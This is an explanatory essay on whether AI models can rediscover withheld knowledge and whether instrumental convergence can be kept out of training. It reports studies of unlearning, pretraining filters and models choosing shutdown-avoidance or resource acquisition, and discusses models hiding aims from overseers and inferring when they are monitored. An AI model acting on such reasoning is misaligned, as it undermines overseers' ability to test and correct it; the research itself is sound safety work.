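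The delays in decision theory and AI theory also had little to do with long proofs. Savage's proof of the learning inequality takes a few lines, but it did not lead at once to quasi-option value, because someone still had to apply it to a choice between developing land and leaving it wild. Richard Bellman described Markov decision processes in 1957, and the argument about swapping the rewards of two rooms requires only counting. Turner and colleagues proved their general theorems 62 years later, after Omohundro and Bostrom had made people wonder whether most goals would lead a machine to seek power.

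A result that needs few tools is more likely to be discovered more than once, because more people can find it. Whitty suggests that advanced mathematical methods make simultaneous discovery less likely, since only a small group knows how to use them. His example is a conjecture about colouring the lines of a network, which Tom Fowler proved in his 1998 doctoral thesis using specialised methods that his supervisor had helped to develop. Whitty thinks there was very little chance that anyone else would prove it that year. Option value needs far fewer tools, because anyone who can compare averages can prove the learning inequality.

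A long delay may mean only that few people were looking, so it does not prove that a question was hard to ask or a use hard to notice. Jordan's theorem went unused for 109 years, but hardly anyone needed it in that time, so we can infer little from the delay about how long a determined search would have taken.

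## Tests of whether AI models can rediscover what was kept from them

Historical records rarely show how long a determined search for a known result would take, but researchers can run such a search with an AI model by hiding the result from it and posing the problem again. In 2026, some groups removed knowledge from trained models, others chose problems solved after training ended, and others trained models only on old text.

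### Removing an algorithm from a trained model

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tested models on 20 classic algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. Training a new model without any text about an algorithm would have cost too much, so they used unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge. They started from three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and made a separate copy for each algorithm.

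Zhao and colleagues made each copy unlearn the algorithm in two stages. They first trained it on about 3,000 examples in which questions about the algorithm received answers such as "I don't know". They then asked it more questions and rewarded only answers that another AI model judged to be readable and to reveal nothing about the algorithm. To prevent the copy from merely learning to open with a refusal, they made its answers begin "Okay, I remember it". Afterwards, 90% to 96% of test answers revealed no knowledge of the algorithm, depending on the model.

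Each copy then had to write a program, with a time limit chosen to rule out the common alternatives to the missing algorithm. The copy could run code, received comments generated by the same model after a failure, and had up to 20 rounds to succeed. Zhao and colleagues ran 128 trials for each algorithm at each of three levels of hint: none, a general hint about the approach, and a step-by-step explanation in words. The table gives the average share of trials that succeeded.

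| Model | Before unlearning, no hint | After, no hint | After, general hint | After, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 81% | 30% | 39% | 73% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38% | 7% | 13% | 47% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 80% | 35% | 41% | 73% |

Without hints, the models between them recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms. A website for programming contests had rated the difficulty of 18 of the 20. All 11 recovered algorithms were among the 12 easier ones, and no copy of any model recovered any of the six harder ones or the two without a rating.

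With a general hint, models succeeded at least once on five of the nine missing algorithms, and with a step-by-step hint they did so on all nine. The general hint helped most on the Bellman-Ford algorithm, which finds shortest routes even when some distances are negative. One model's success rate there rose from 0 to 84%, so it could evidently write the program once it had the right approach. Even with every step explained, no model succeeded more than 19% of the time on Hierholzer's algorithm, which finds a route that uses every link in a network exactly once.

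### Why the success rates are upper bounds

A copy can succeed either by rediscovering the algorithm or by using knowledge that unlearning failed to remove. The success rate counts both, so Zhao and colleagues treat it as an approximate upper bound on the rate of rediscovery for these models. One model solved the Dijkstra task in 56% of trials, but 28% of its test answers still revealed knowledge of Dijkstra's algorithm, so some of those successes may have come from leftover knowledge. The same model solved the Kadane task in 96% of trials even though its test answers revealed no knowledge of Kadane's algorithm, which is better evidence of rediscovery.

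The bound is only approximate, because unlearning can also damage abilities the model needs for rediscovery. After Gemma-4-12B unlearned one text-processing algorithm, its score on a set of mathematics contest problems fell from 82% to 46%. On average, unlearning lowered its score to 68%, and lowered Qwen3-4B-Thinking's only from 81% to 77%.

The reward may also have discouraged the copies from working out Dijkstra's algorithm, because the judge's instructions counted any correct account of its core steps as a failure, even if the answer presented them as a fresh derivation. Zhao and colleagues kept the programming tasks out of the training to reduce this risk. The copies still wrote the program when given detailed hints, but they may have been less likely than before to think of the idea. A model that had never read about the algorithm would have neither handicap and might do better.

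The 128 trials don't rule out a small chance of success either. If a copy had a 1% chance of succeeding in each trial, there would be a 28% chance that all 128 failed, but 1,000 trials would almost certainly include a success. Zhao and colleagues suggest that more trials may uncover more algorithms than more rounds of revision. Comments on failed programs raised one model's average success rate from 21% to 30%, but did not increase the number of algorithms it recovered.

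### A short program that no copy found

The Boyer-Moore vote, which is only a few lines long, was the one easier algorithm that no copy recovered without hints. It finds the item that makes up more than half of a list, in a single pass with almost no storage. It keeps one candidate and a counter. When the counter is at zero, the next item becomes the candidate and the counter is set to one. Otherwise, the counter goes up by one if the next item matches the candidate and down by one if it doesn't. In the list B, A, A, C, A, the first A cancels the B, the C cancels the second A, and the last A remains. The method works because each cancellation removes two different items, and the other items are too few to cancel the majority.

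Kadane's algorithm, which is about as short, finds the stretch of consecutive numbers with the largest sum. At each position it takes either the number there or that number plus the best sum ending just before it, whichever is larger. For 3, −5, 4, −1, 2 these values are 3, −2, 4, 3 and 5, and the answer is the largest of them, 5. All three models recovered this algorithm without hints in 83% to 98% of trials.

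Someone who works through a list and asks what to carry forward is likely to find Kadane's rule. The vote requires a less obvious idea, which is to let different items cancel. With general hints, the three models succeeded on the vote in at most 5.5% of trials, but with a step-by-step hint they succeeded in 44%, 88% and 100%. One submission that didn't use cancellation picked 64 items by a fixed rule and checked whether any of them was the majority item. It passed the automatic tests, but Zhao and colleagues rejected it because it would fail on some lists.

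### Names as a route to stored knowledge

Zhao and colleagues also left four models' knowledge of algorithms in place and blocked only the names, by preventing the models from producing the word pieces that begin them. Average success fell by 23 percentage points, while scores on other mathematics and programming tests fell by only about 4 to 6. The drop was largest for some of the harder algorithms. For example, one task was to find the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal splits a network in two. Qwen3-4B-Thinking normally succeeded in 70% of trials, but in none once the algorithm's names were blocked.

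Two of the four models were larger, with 27 and 31 billion parameters. Their success rates fell from 94% to 76% and from 99% to 78%, but each still solved every task at least once. Both models' training had included the algorithms, so these results do not show that larger models could rediscover them.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a similar effect with scientific theories. The task was to decide which of two rival explanations was a reinterpretation, in three historical cases and two invented ones. A model with 20 billion parameters was right in 87% of trials with the real names, but in only 48% when neutral labels replaced them (guessing would give 50%). However, the model chose correctly between Einstein's relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the aether all 12 times, even without names. It may have judged that case correctly, or the description may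 still have been recognisable.

In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues take the same precaution by restating landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's technical terms. A test of whether a model can rediscover option value would need it too, since a model that has read Arrow and Fisher may give a good answer about "irreversible development" because the words are familiar.

### Mathematics problems solved in 2026

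Another way to withhold a result is to choose one that people found after a model's training ended. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, collected 110 mathematics problems that were open at the start of 2026 and solved later that year. They gave 40 of these problems to seven AI agents, which are models that can run programs and work through a task in many steps. Each agent had three hours per problem and had to write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

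The agents had no web access in the closed-book condition. Many stopped within minutes, so Yao and colleagues also ran a version that kept restarting them until time ran out. The table shows results from that version.

| Model | Closed-book, all problems | Closed-book, eligible problems | With web access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 7 of 40 | 4 of 15 | 27 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 of 40 | 3 of 30 | 24 of 40 |
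| Kimi-K3 | 3 of 40 | 3 of 33 | 15 of 40 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 of 40 | 1 of 5 | 15 of 40 |
| GPT-6-luna | 2 of 40 | 2 of 15 | 16 of 40 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 16 | 13 of 40 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 of 40 | 0 of 19 | 2 of 40 |

For each model, Yao and colleagues excluded problems whose solution appeared before the model's training ended. They also excluded problems whose key mathematics came from the same family of models, because a newer model may have absorbed what an older one found. OpenAI's models had solved so many of the 40 problems that only 15 remained eligible for OpenAI's two entries.

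These exclusions did not lower GPT-6.1-sol's success rate. It solved 4 of the 15 eligible problems and 3 of the other 25. The numbers are small, but they do not suggest that earlier solutions by related models helped it.

Yao and colleagues counted 53 successes in runs without access to the published solutions. Of these, 44 were on three problems, all of which people had solved with short constructions. In some of the successful runs, agents could search material from before the solutions appeared, but access to this material made no consistent difference.

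With full web access, the agents usually looked up the answer instead of working it out. In 167 of 181 successes, they had opened a page containing a solution. Agents failed in all 28 attempts at one of Paul Erdős's problems when they had no access to the published proof. With web access, 11 of 14 attempts succeeded, each after the agent opened the problem's page or its discussion thread. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, saw similar behaviour when agents had to discover the rules of simulated worlds. Agents sometimes read old logs, when these were visible, instead of gathering new evidence.

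The agents also solved more problems when they were restarted instead of being allowed to stop. Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from solving none of the 40 problems to solving four, and GPT-6.1-sol went from two to seven. A model's first failure is therefore a poor measure of what it can do with more time.

### Research with less guidance

The researchers in both the algorithm study and OpenFrontiers supplied an exact question, but a discoverer often has to find the question first, as the slow spread of the learning inequality showed. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, left more of that work to the agents. They gave agents the broad research question and experimental materials from each of three recent machine learning papers, but not the findings. One question was whether a game-playing system forms internal plans. The agents had no web access and had to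 choose their own experiments.

Du and Chung used a system called Station, in which six agents pursue separate lines of research and read one another's reports. A supervising agent discouraged them from abandoning a line of work too early. Station's agents recovered 63% of the papers' findings on average, compared with 15% for an OpenAI system in which one agent assigns tasks to the others. On the question about plans, Station recovered 76% with the supervisor and regular prompts to reflect on progress, and 58% without them.

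Du and Chung removed nothing from the models, and one of the papers dates from 2025, so some of its findings could have been in the training data. But that cannot explain most of the difference, because other systems built on the same models recovered only 6% to 19% of that paper's findings. In two other projects, which had no hidden paper, some of the agents' findings closely matched ones that people published after the models' training ended.

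The agents were weakest at follow-up questions. For example, they often found what the game-playing system was representing but missed that it planned both forwards from its position and backwards from its goal. They did worst, at 42%, on the most open-ended task, which required them to train the networks they were studying.

### Models trained only on old text

A model trained only on old text should have no later knowledge to remove. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. They suggest testing whether models like this can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or Turing's theoretical computer of 1936.

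An early test of this kind used Python, a programming language created decades after 1930. Models received a few example programs and had 100 attempts at each new problem. Those trained on old text did much worse than otherwise identical models trained on the modern web, though larger old-text models did slightly better than smaller ones. The old-text models' correct programs were all either one line long or small changes to an example. In the best case, a model was given a function that shifts each letter five places along the alphabet and wrote the function that reverses it by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

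Some later knowledge had leaked into talkie. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters gave details of Franklin Roosevelt's laws of the 1930s, and the 13-billion-parameter version had some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Old documents can carry a wrong date or a modern introduction, and the filter missed some of these. Levine and colleagues also used current Claude models to train talkie to hold a conversation, which gave it some modern habits. For instance, the smaller version tended to answer in lists.

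*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check for such leaks using 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. If a model correctly answers a question about an event after its cutoff, its training data probably includes later text. This check works for dated events, but a leaked idea is harder to detect because a model that correctly derives a later theorem could have either seen it in training or discovered it.

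The best-known proposal for such models came from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Levine and colleagues repeat the question but do not test it. *GPT-1905*, by the developer mhla, describes a smaller model with 3.3 billion parameters, the successor to one with a cutoff of 1900. Its training text includes early work by Max Planck and Lorentz and stops just before Einstein's papers on special relativity and the photon. The description reports how well the model predicts text but does not mention any attempt to derive relativity.

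A failure by either model would be weak evidence about what a stronger one could do. The smaller model learned from about 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and talkie from 260 billion. Scanning errors in old books also slow learning. In one of Levine and colleagues' comparisons, a model trained on uncorrected scans performed 30% as well as one trained on careful transcriptions. They estimate they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far weaker than the models that solve research problems in 2026.

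### What stronger systems have found

The seven agents failed to solve most of the 40 problems, although other AI systems had already solved 27 of the 40 without a published answer to copy. The low scores therefore apply only to these models, with one attempt and three hours per problem. The seven did not include OpenAI's or Anthropic's strongest models.

Yao and colleagues found that an AI system was credited with the key mathematics in the published solutions to 55 of the 110 problems. The share was 14 of 34 for solutions from the first half of the year and 41 of 76 for those from July to September. These figures are not a success rate, because Yao and colleagues searched for solved problems, partly in public releases of AI-produced solutions, and nobody knows how many other problems the same systems tried and failed to solve.

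AI has helped to settle some famous problems. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) mentions two. One is a solution of the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow that breaks down after a finite time. The other is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which said that certain functions built from polynomials can always be reversed by functions of the same kind. Terence Tao (July 2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. The Boyer-Moore vote is also much easier to check than to find, but an AI model did find the counterexample.

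These successes are better evidence about what a capable reasoner can do than the failures of models with 4 to 13 billion parameters. They show that AI can find long proofs and unexpected examples, but people had already posed the problems and, in many cases, agreed that they were important.

### Where option value fits

None of the tests above withheld option value or instrumental convergence, so where these two ideas fall on this scale of difficulty is an inference. One reason to expect them to be easy to rediscover is that the two inequalities follow from general rules. Uzunoglu and colleagues discuss the distinction between facts that follow from rules and facts that someone has to observe. A model trained on text from before 1931 would need no later observation to prove either inequality, but it could not work out by reasoning alone who became president in 1933.

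Uzunoglu and colleagues doubt that discoveries fit neatly into either group, because discoveries often begin with a guess. In their theory, a model that proposes new statements will also propose false ones. If half the plausible candidates are true, it will produce an average of one false statement for every discovery. False guesses matter less when the claims are short and mathematical, since the model can try to prove each claim and discard those it can't prove.

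If a model were asked to prove the learning inequality, the short proof would probably be no harder to find than Kadane's algorithm, which models with 4 billion parameters found in most trials. The problems in OpenFrontiers are much harder, even the three with short constructions, because all of them were open research questions.

A model could also use option value without stating the inequality. Suppose someone gives it the figures from the valley example and says that news about the plants will arrive before the next period. It would find by working backwards that waiting is better, even without a name for quasi-option value. A system that can solve such problems one at a time has much of the practical benefit of the idea.

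The more specialised results are probably harder to rediscover. Copying an option with shares and borrowed money, like the vote, depends on a step that is hard to think of. The counting theorem of Turner and colleagues is easier to approach through a small case. With three rooms, one can list all six rankings and count how many make each corridor the better choice. Proving the theorem for a general Markov decision process takes more work, though probably much less than the problems that AI systems solved in 2026.

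The tests provide the least evidence on whether a model would ask these questions unprompted. Asking them was the slow step for people in both environmental economics and AI theory. Du and Chung came closest to testing this step, and their agents often missed follow-up questions even when they had the main question.

Models trained on old text offer a more direct test. Keynes asked in 1921 why more evidence should improve decisions, and Hosiasson published the first answer in 1931, so talkie's cutoff falls between the two. Researchers could give a larger model of this kind Keynes's question and see whether it reaches the learning inequality. They could then describe only the choice between developing a valley and waiting, and see whether it mentions the value of later information unprompted. To rule out a leak, they would also have to search its training text for later work on decisions,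 because checking against a list of historical events would not detect such work.

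## Whether such results can be kept from a capable mathematical reasoner

Two proposals would leave whole subjects out of an AI system's training. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes STEM AI, a model trained only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. In 2023 another researcher argued for removing AI alignment and machine learning research from the training text of general-purpose models. Neither proposal aimed to hide option value or any other part of abstract decision theory, so neither fails just because such ideas are easy to derive. That ease matters more to a developer who hopes a system trained on mathematics will never work out that resources and open options are useful.

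### What each proposal would withhold

STEM AI is a domain-restricted system, which developers train on a limited range of subjects so that it lacks knowledge they think dangerous. Hubinger wanted it to lack an understanding of people, because a system without detailed models of human behaviour would be much less able to trick its overseers. The developers would also use transparency tools, which examine what happens inside a model, to check that it was reasoning only about its problems.

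Hubinger thought that even with this restriction, the systems that performed best on the training problems would, in the limit, probably have convergent instrumental goals and come into conflict with humans. Developers would have to prevent this in real systems. Hubinger suggested that they either try to stop the model from searching for ways to achieve any objective of its own, or ensure that any such search is *myopic*, so that the model evaluates each output by a fixed standard and not by its later consequences.

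Myopia could work even if the system had learned the theory. A robot at the fork that optimizes only its next step could prove the theorem of Turner and colleagues and still have no reason to keep more options open.

The restriction would prevent STEM AI from helping with research on aligning AI with people, because that requires thinking about people. Hubinger worried that its inventions might make other advanced systems easier to build without making them any safer. A model that thinks only about permitted subjects might also create another model without that limit.

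The 2023 proposal concerned models that behave well in tests while hiding other aims. To succeed, such a model would need to know that it is an AI system in training, how training works, how tests differ from real use, what its overseers are looking for and, if they examine its internal workings, roughly how they do so. Under the proposal, developers would remove documents containing this information from the training data. The crudest version would leave out the main forums for alignment research and a large archive of machine learning papers, which the author guessed would remove about 80% of the relevant material. Developers could teach a model alignment research later, once they had found it safe.

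Much of the discussion of instrumental convergence is on those same forums, so this filter would also remove it as a side effect. The author accepted that a model might work out the withheld facts from the rest of the internet, but thought it almost certainly could not do so from scratch.

### The argument that withholding cannot work

The argument against hiding option value itself has three premises:

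1. The results need only expected value and maximisation.
2. Any system that is good at mathematics has both.
3. A reasoner that has the premises of a proof can reach its conclusion.

If all three are true, removing the texts that state the results does not remove the results.

Expected value and maximisation are enough to derive the two inequalities, and quasi-option value follows from those. The counting theorem and pricing an option by copying it each require a further idea.

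It is also hard to imagine a system that is good at mathematics but cannot average or compare numbers. Removing probability theory would not be enough to keep the result from such a system, because one version of the learning inequality does not use it. The table shows next period's benefits in the valley example as plain numbers.

| | Developed | Wild | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants useful | 10 | 20 | 20 |
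| Plants useless | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 30 |

The right-hand total cannot be smaller than either of the others, because the right-hand number in every row is at least as large as the two beside it. Dividing the totals by two gives the averages for even odds, 15 and 10, and their difference, 5, is the quasi-option value. A child who can add could check this without knowing any probability.

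The claim that a reasoner "can reach" the conclusion is less clear. It may mean that a capable system would find the proof if asked, which is likely given how short the proof is and the experiments on rediscovery. But withholding the result is pointless only if someone will ask or the system will think of the question itself.

In response to worries about training text, one participant on an online forum for alignment researchers argued, plausibly, that a system capable of taking over the world could come up with such ideas itself. Another answered that text might have more effect at an intermediate stage, when a system can already interfere with its own training but cannot yet foresee everything that might go wrong.

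### What a filter would have to remove

A developer would struggle to remove every text that uses the inequalities, because they occur far outside the literature on option value. One example is *optimal stopping*, the theory of when to stop waiting for something better. In a typical exercise, a player rolls a die and receives that number of dollars, but may reject the first roll and take a second instead. A single roll is worth $3.50 on average, so the player should keep a 4, 5 or 6 and reroll anything lower. The game is then worth ½ × 5 + ½ × 3.5 = $4.25, which is $0.75 more than a single roll, and this difference is the option value of the reroll. The right to a third roll would raise the value of the game to about $4.67.

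Markov decision processes would have to go too. The standard equation for solving them is

V\*(s) = R(s) + γ × max E[V\*(next state)],

where the maximum is over the actions available in state s. If the agent gains an extra action, the maximum cannot fall, so neither can the value of the state. Programs that find the shortest route through a network solve a simpler version of this problem, in which nothing is left to chance. Opening a new road can never make the shortest route longer, which is the menu inequality with distances in place of payoffs.

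A filter on option pricing would also have to cover insurance. A call option pays the larger of zero and the share price minus the strike price, and a policy with a $1,000 deductible pays the larger of zero and the loss minus $1,000. If the loss is certain to be $1,000, the policy pays nothing. If the loss is equally likely to be zero or $2,000, the average loss is still $1,000, but the policy pays $500 on average. Greater uncertainty raises the value of the policy for the same reason that volatility raises the value of a share option.

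In biology, removing the papers on hoarding would still leave the rest of foraging theory, which includes another stopping problem. A bird in a bush with few berries left has to decide when to fly to the next bush, without knowing how many berries it will find there.

A filter this wide would remove a large part of applied mathematics, and with it much of what makes a mathematical system useful. The system could still learn the menu inequality from pure mathematics, where students learn early that the largest number in a set is at least as large as the largest number in any of its subsets.

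### Removing a fact that follows from others

Unlearning researchers have found a similar problem with ordinary facts. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the term *deep unlearning* for removing a fact so that it no longer follows from the facts a model retains.

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, tested whether facts removed by unlearning could still be inferred from what a model retained. They used five methods to remove 200 facts from each of two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They then used a stronger AI model to rate how well each removed fact could be inferred from related facts that the original model still held. In most cases, unlearning scored at least 20% lower on this test than on one that asked only about the removed fact. For example, one model no longer assigned high confidence to B+H Architects having created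 Brookfield Place in Toronto, but it still linked the firm to a property company and that company to the building as its owner.

The stronger model made these inferences, so the test shows what an outsider could infer from a model's answers, not what the model would infer on its own. The inference about the architects is also a reasonable guess, not a proof. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that, in tests of six unlearning methods on three models, supposedly removed knowledge could still be recovered through other lines of reasoning. This was often easy, and sometimes easier with multi-step questions than with direct ones.

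An obvious remedy is to remove the supporting facts as well. Wang, Niu and colleagues tried this with facts from the Harry Potter novels in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026). A model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still infer it from the fact that Arthur Weasley is the father of both. If it also forgets that Arthur is Ron's father, it can use their mother, Molly, instead. Wang and colleagues searched for such chains of facts behind 100 target facts. They then removed the targets alone, the targets with every supporting fact they had found, or the targets with a *minimum cut*, the set of supporting facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every chain they had found.

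The table gives their results for one unlearning method. The forgetting score is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if every chain in the test is broken.

| Facts removed | Qwen3.5-27B: forgetting | Qwen3.5-27B: reasoning test | Gemma4-31B: forgetting | Gemma4-31B: reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90% | 0 | 81% |
| Targets only | 0.80 | 89% | 0.55 | 74% |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.96 | 87% | 1.00 | 0% |
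| Targets and a minimum cut | 0.93 | 89% | 0.69 | 70% |

Removing all the supporting facts with one method reduced the Gemma model's reasoning score to zero but lowered the Qwen model's only slightly. A second method also reduced Gemma's score to zero, and three others left it between 11% and 71%. Gemma still scored above 70% on a general knowledge test with all five methods, so it had not lost all its knowledge. The damage from removing all the supporting facts evidently depends on both the model and the method.

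These were facts about fictional characters, and very little else depends on who Ron's father is. The learning inequality would be a much worse target. To block its short proof, a developer would have to remove one of the steps and everything the model could use to recover it. The steps follow almost immediately from the meanings of "largest" and "average", so a model that could not recover them would be little use for mathematics.

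### A result that nobody asks for

A system that can derive a result may never do so. A program that can multiply any two ten-digit numbers would need more than 1,000 years to compute all the possible products, even at a billion per second. There are infinitely many theorems, most of them of no interest to anyone, so a system needs some reason to look for a particular one.

The chance of an unprompted discovery depends on how many problems the system solves. Suppose each problem has a one in a million chance of leading it to the general idea of option value. The chance that it has found the idea is 0.1% after 1,000 problems and over 99.99% after ten million. A specialised system that a few engineers consult might therefore never find the idea, while one with millions of users almost certainly would. Nobody has measured the real chance per problem, and it would be much higher for problems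 about planning than for problems about prime numbers.

Developers usually keep a model's parameters fixed while people use it, so the model starts each session without what it worked out in earlier ones, unless someone has saved that work in notes the model can read or trained the model on it. A model could derive option value from scratch in many separate sessions. Developers therefore have some control over what a system accumulates, but little over what it does within one long task, where it can find the best plan for a particular problem without stating any general rule.

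### What the inequality leaves out

Neither inequality is about machines or the people who oversee them. A system that proved both would need further premises to have a reason to avoid shutdown, and still more to make a workable plan.

| What the system would need | Whether mathematics alone provides it |
|---|---|
| Extra options never lower the best achievable value | Yes |
| It is a machine that people can switch off | No |
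| Certain behaviour would lead people to switch it off | No |
| How those people test and monitor it | No |
| A goal that it could not achieve after shutdown | No, this depends on its training |

The reasoner would also have to apply the theory to itself and be disposed to act on it. Thorstad's distinction implies that knowing something would be useful is different from pursuing it.

The 2023 proposal is to withhold facts like those in the middle rows. For example, if overseers choose one of 1,000 hidden tests at random, a system with no evidence about their choice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing it, however well it reasons.

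Withholding such facts from the training text helps only as long as the system can't get them elsewhere. They can't be derived by mathematics alone, but a system with web access may look them up, as the agents in OpenFrontiers looked up published proofs. A system may also infer them from differences between tests and ordinary work, and a better reasoner needs fewer clues to do so. The protection is therefore likely to weaken as systems become more capable and gain more access.

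### How training text affects behaviour

Text can also influence a system's behavior even when the system could have worked out the content itself. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by varying the text about AI in the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 550 billion tokens, with the last 50 billion or so in a separate stage of higher-quality text.

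For one model, Tice and colleagues used a list of blocked terms to filter out discussion of AI and unfavourable portrayals of intelligent non-human characters such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The list flagged 9.30% of the documents in the main stage and 7.88% in the last one, and the team replaced these with extra copies of other documents. Two more models received unfiltered text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions. The systems choose badly in one set of these documents and well in the other.

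Each model then had to choose between two actions in 4,174 short scenarios. The misaligned action would always help with many different goals, such as by avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and Tice and colleagues held out the rest to see whether any effect carried over. They also gave all the models the same further training in following instructions and behaving safely. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last column shows this for the covered scenarios after the further training, when the models were told to be helpful, honest and harmless.

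| Training text | Covered scenarios | Held-out scenarios | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, plus AI systems choosing badly | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Unfiltered, plus AI systems choosing well | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Filtering reduced the misaligned choices by 14 percentage points in the covered scenarios and 18 in the others, though the difference was only 6 points after further training. The filtered model averaged 48% on seven standard tests, compared with 49% for the unfiltered model, and the two scored the same on school mathematics problems. This supports the 2023 author's guess that developers could remove text about AI with little loss, at least for small models.

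However, adding good examples worked much better than filtering. Many of the added documents described an AI system that considers a misaligned action and decides against it. The model that chose such actions least often had therefore been trained on many descriptions of them. If this also holds for more capable systems, what a text implies about AI behavior may matter more than whether it mentions the advantages of avoiding shutdown.

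Bad examples had a less consistent effect. After the further training, the model that had read them throughout its original training did better than the unfiltered one, possibly because early exposure made the behaviour easier to train away. But when Tice and colleagues added bad examples only at the very end of the original training, the model still chose the misaligned action 43% of the time after the further training.

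Those late additions made up less than a thousandth of all the text the model was trained on. Before the further training, bad examples raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 74%, and good examples lowered it to 1%. The participant who thought a powerful system would generate its own dangerous ideas had added that small amounts of text would not change a system with strong motives to take over the world. The experiment does not contradict this, because its models had no such motives, and the unfiltered model's 45% was close to the 50% that guessing would give. But the experiment shows that a small amount of text can matter before a system has settled tendencies.

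The models answered questions about single decisions and could not have carried out the actions they chose. Tice and colleagues trained only one model for each mixture of texts, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The filter also removed discussion of AI in general, so it is unclear how much of its effect came from removing arguments about power and how much from removing stories about evil robots. The study did not test whether any model, trained with or without the filter, could derive instrumental convergence.

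Tice and colleagues prefer adding good examples to removing bad ones, but they still see a use for filters. For instance, filters could remove detailed discussions of how overseers monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help the model infer when it is being watched. They also cite earlier research where careful filtering left models deeply ignorant of particular technical subjects.
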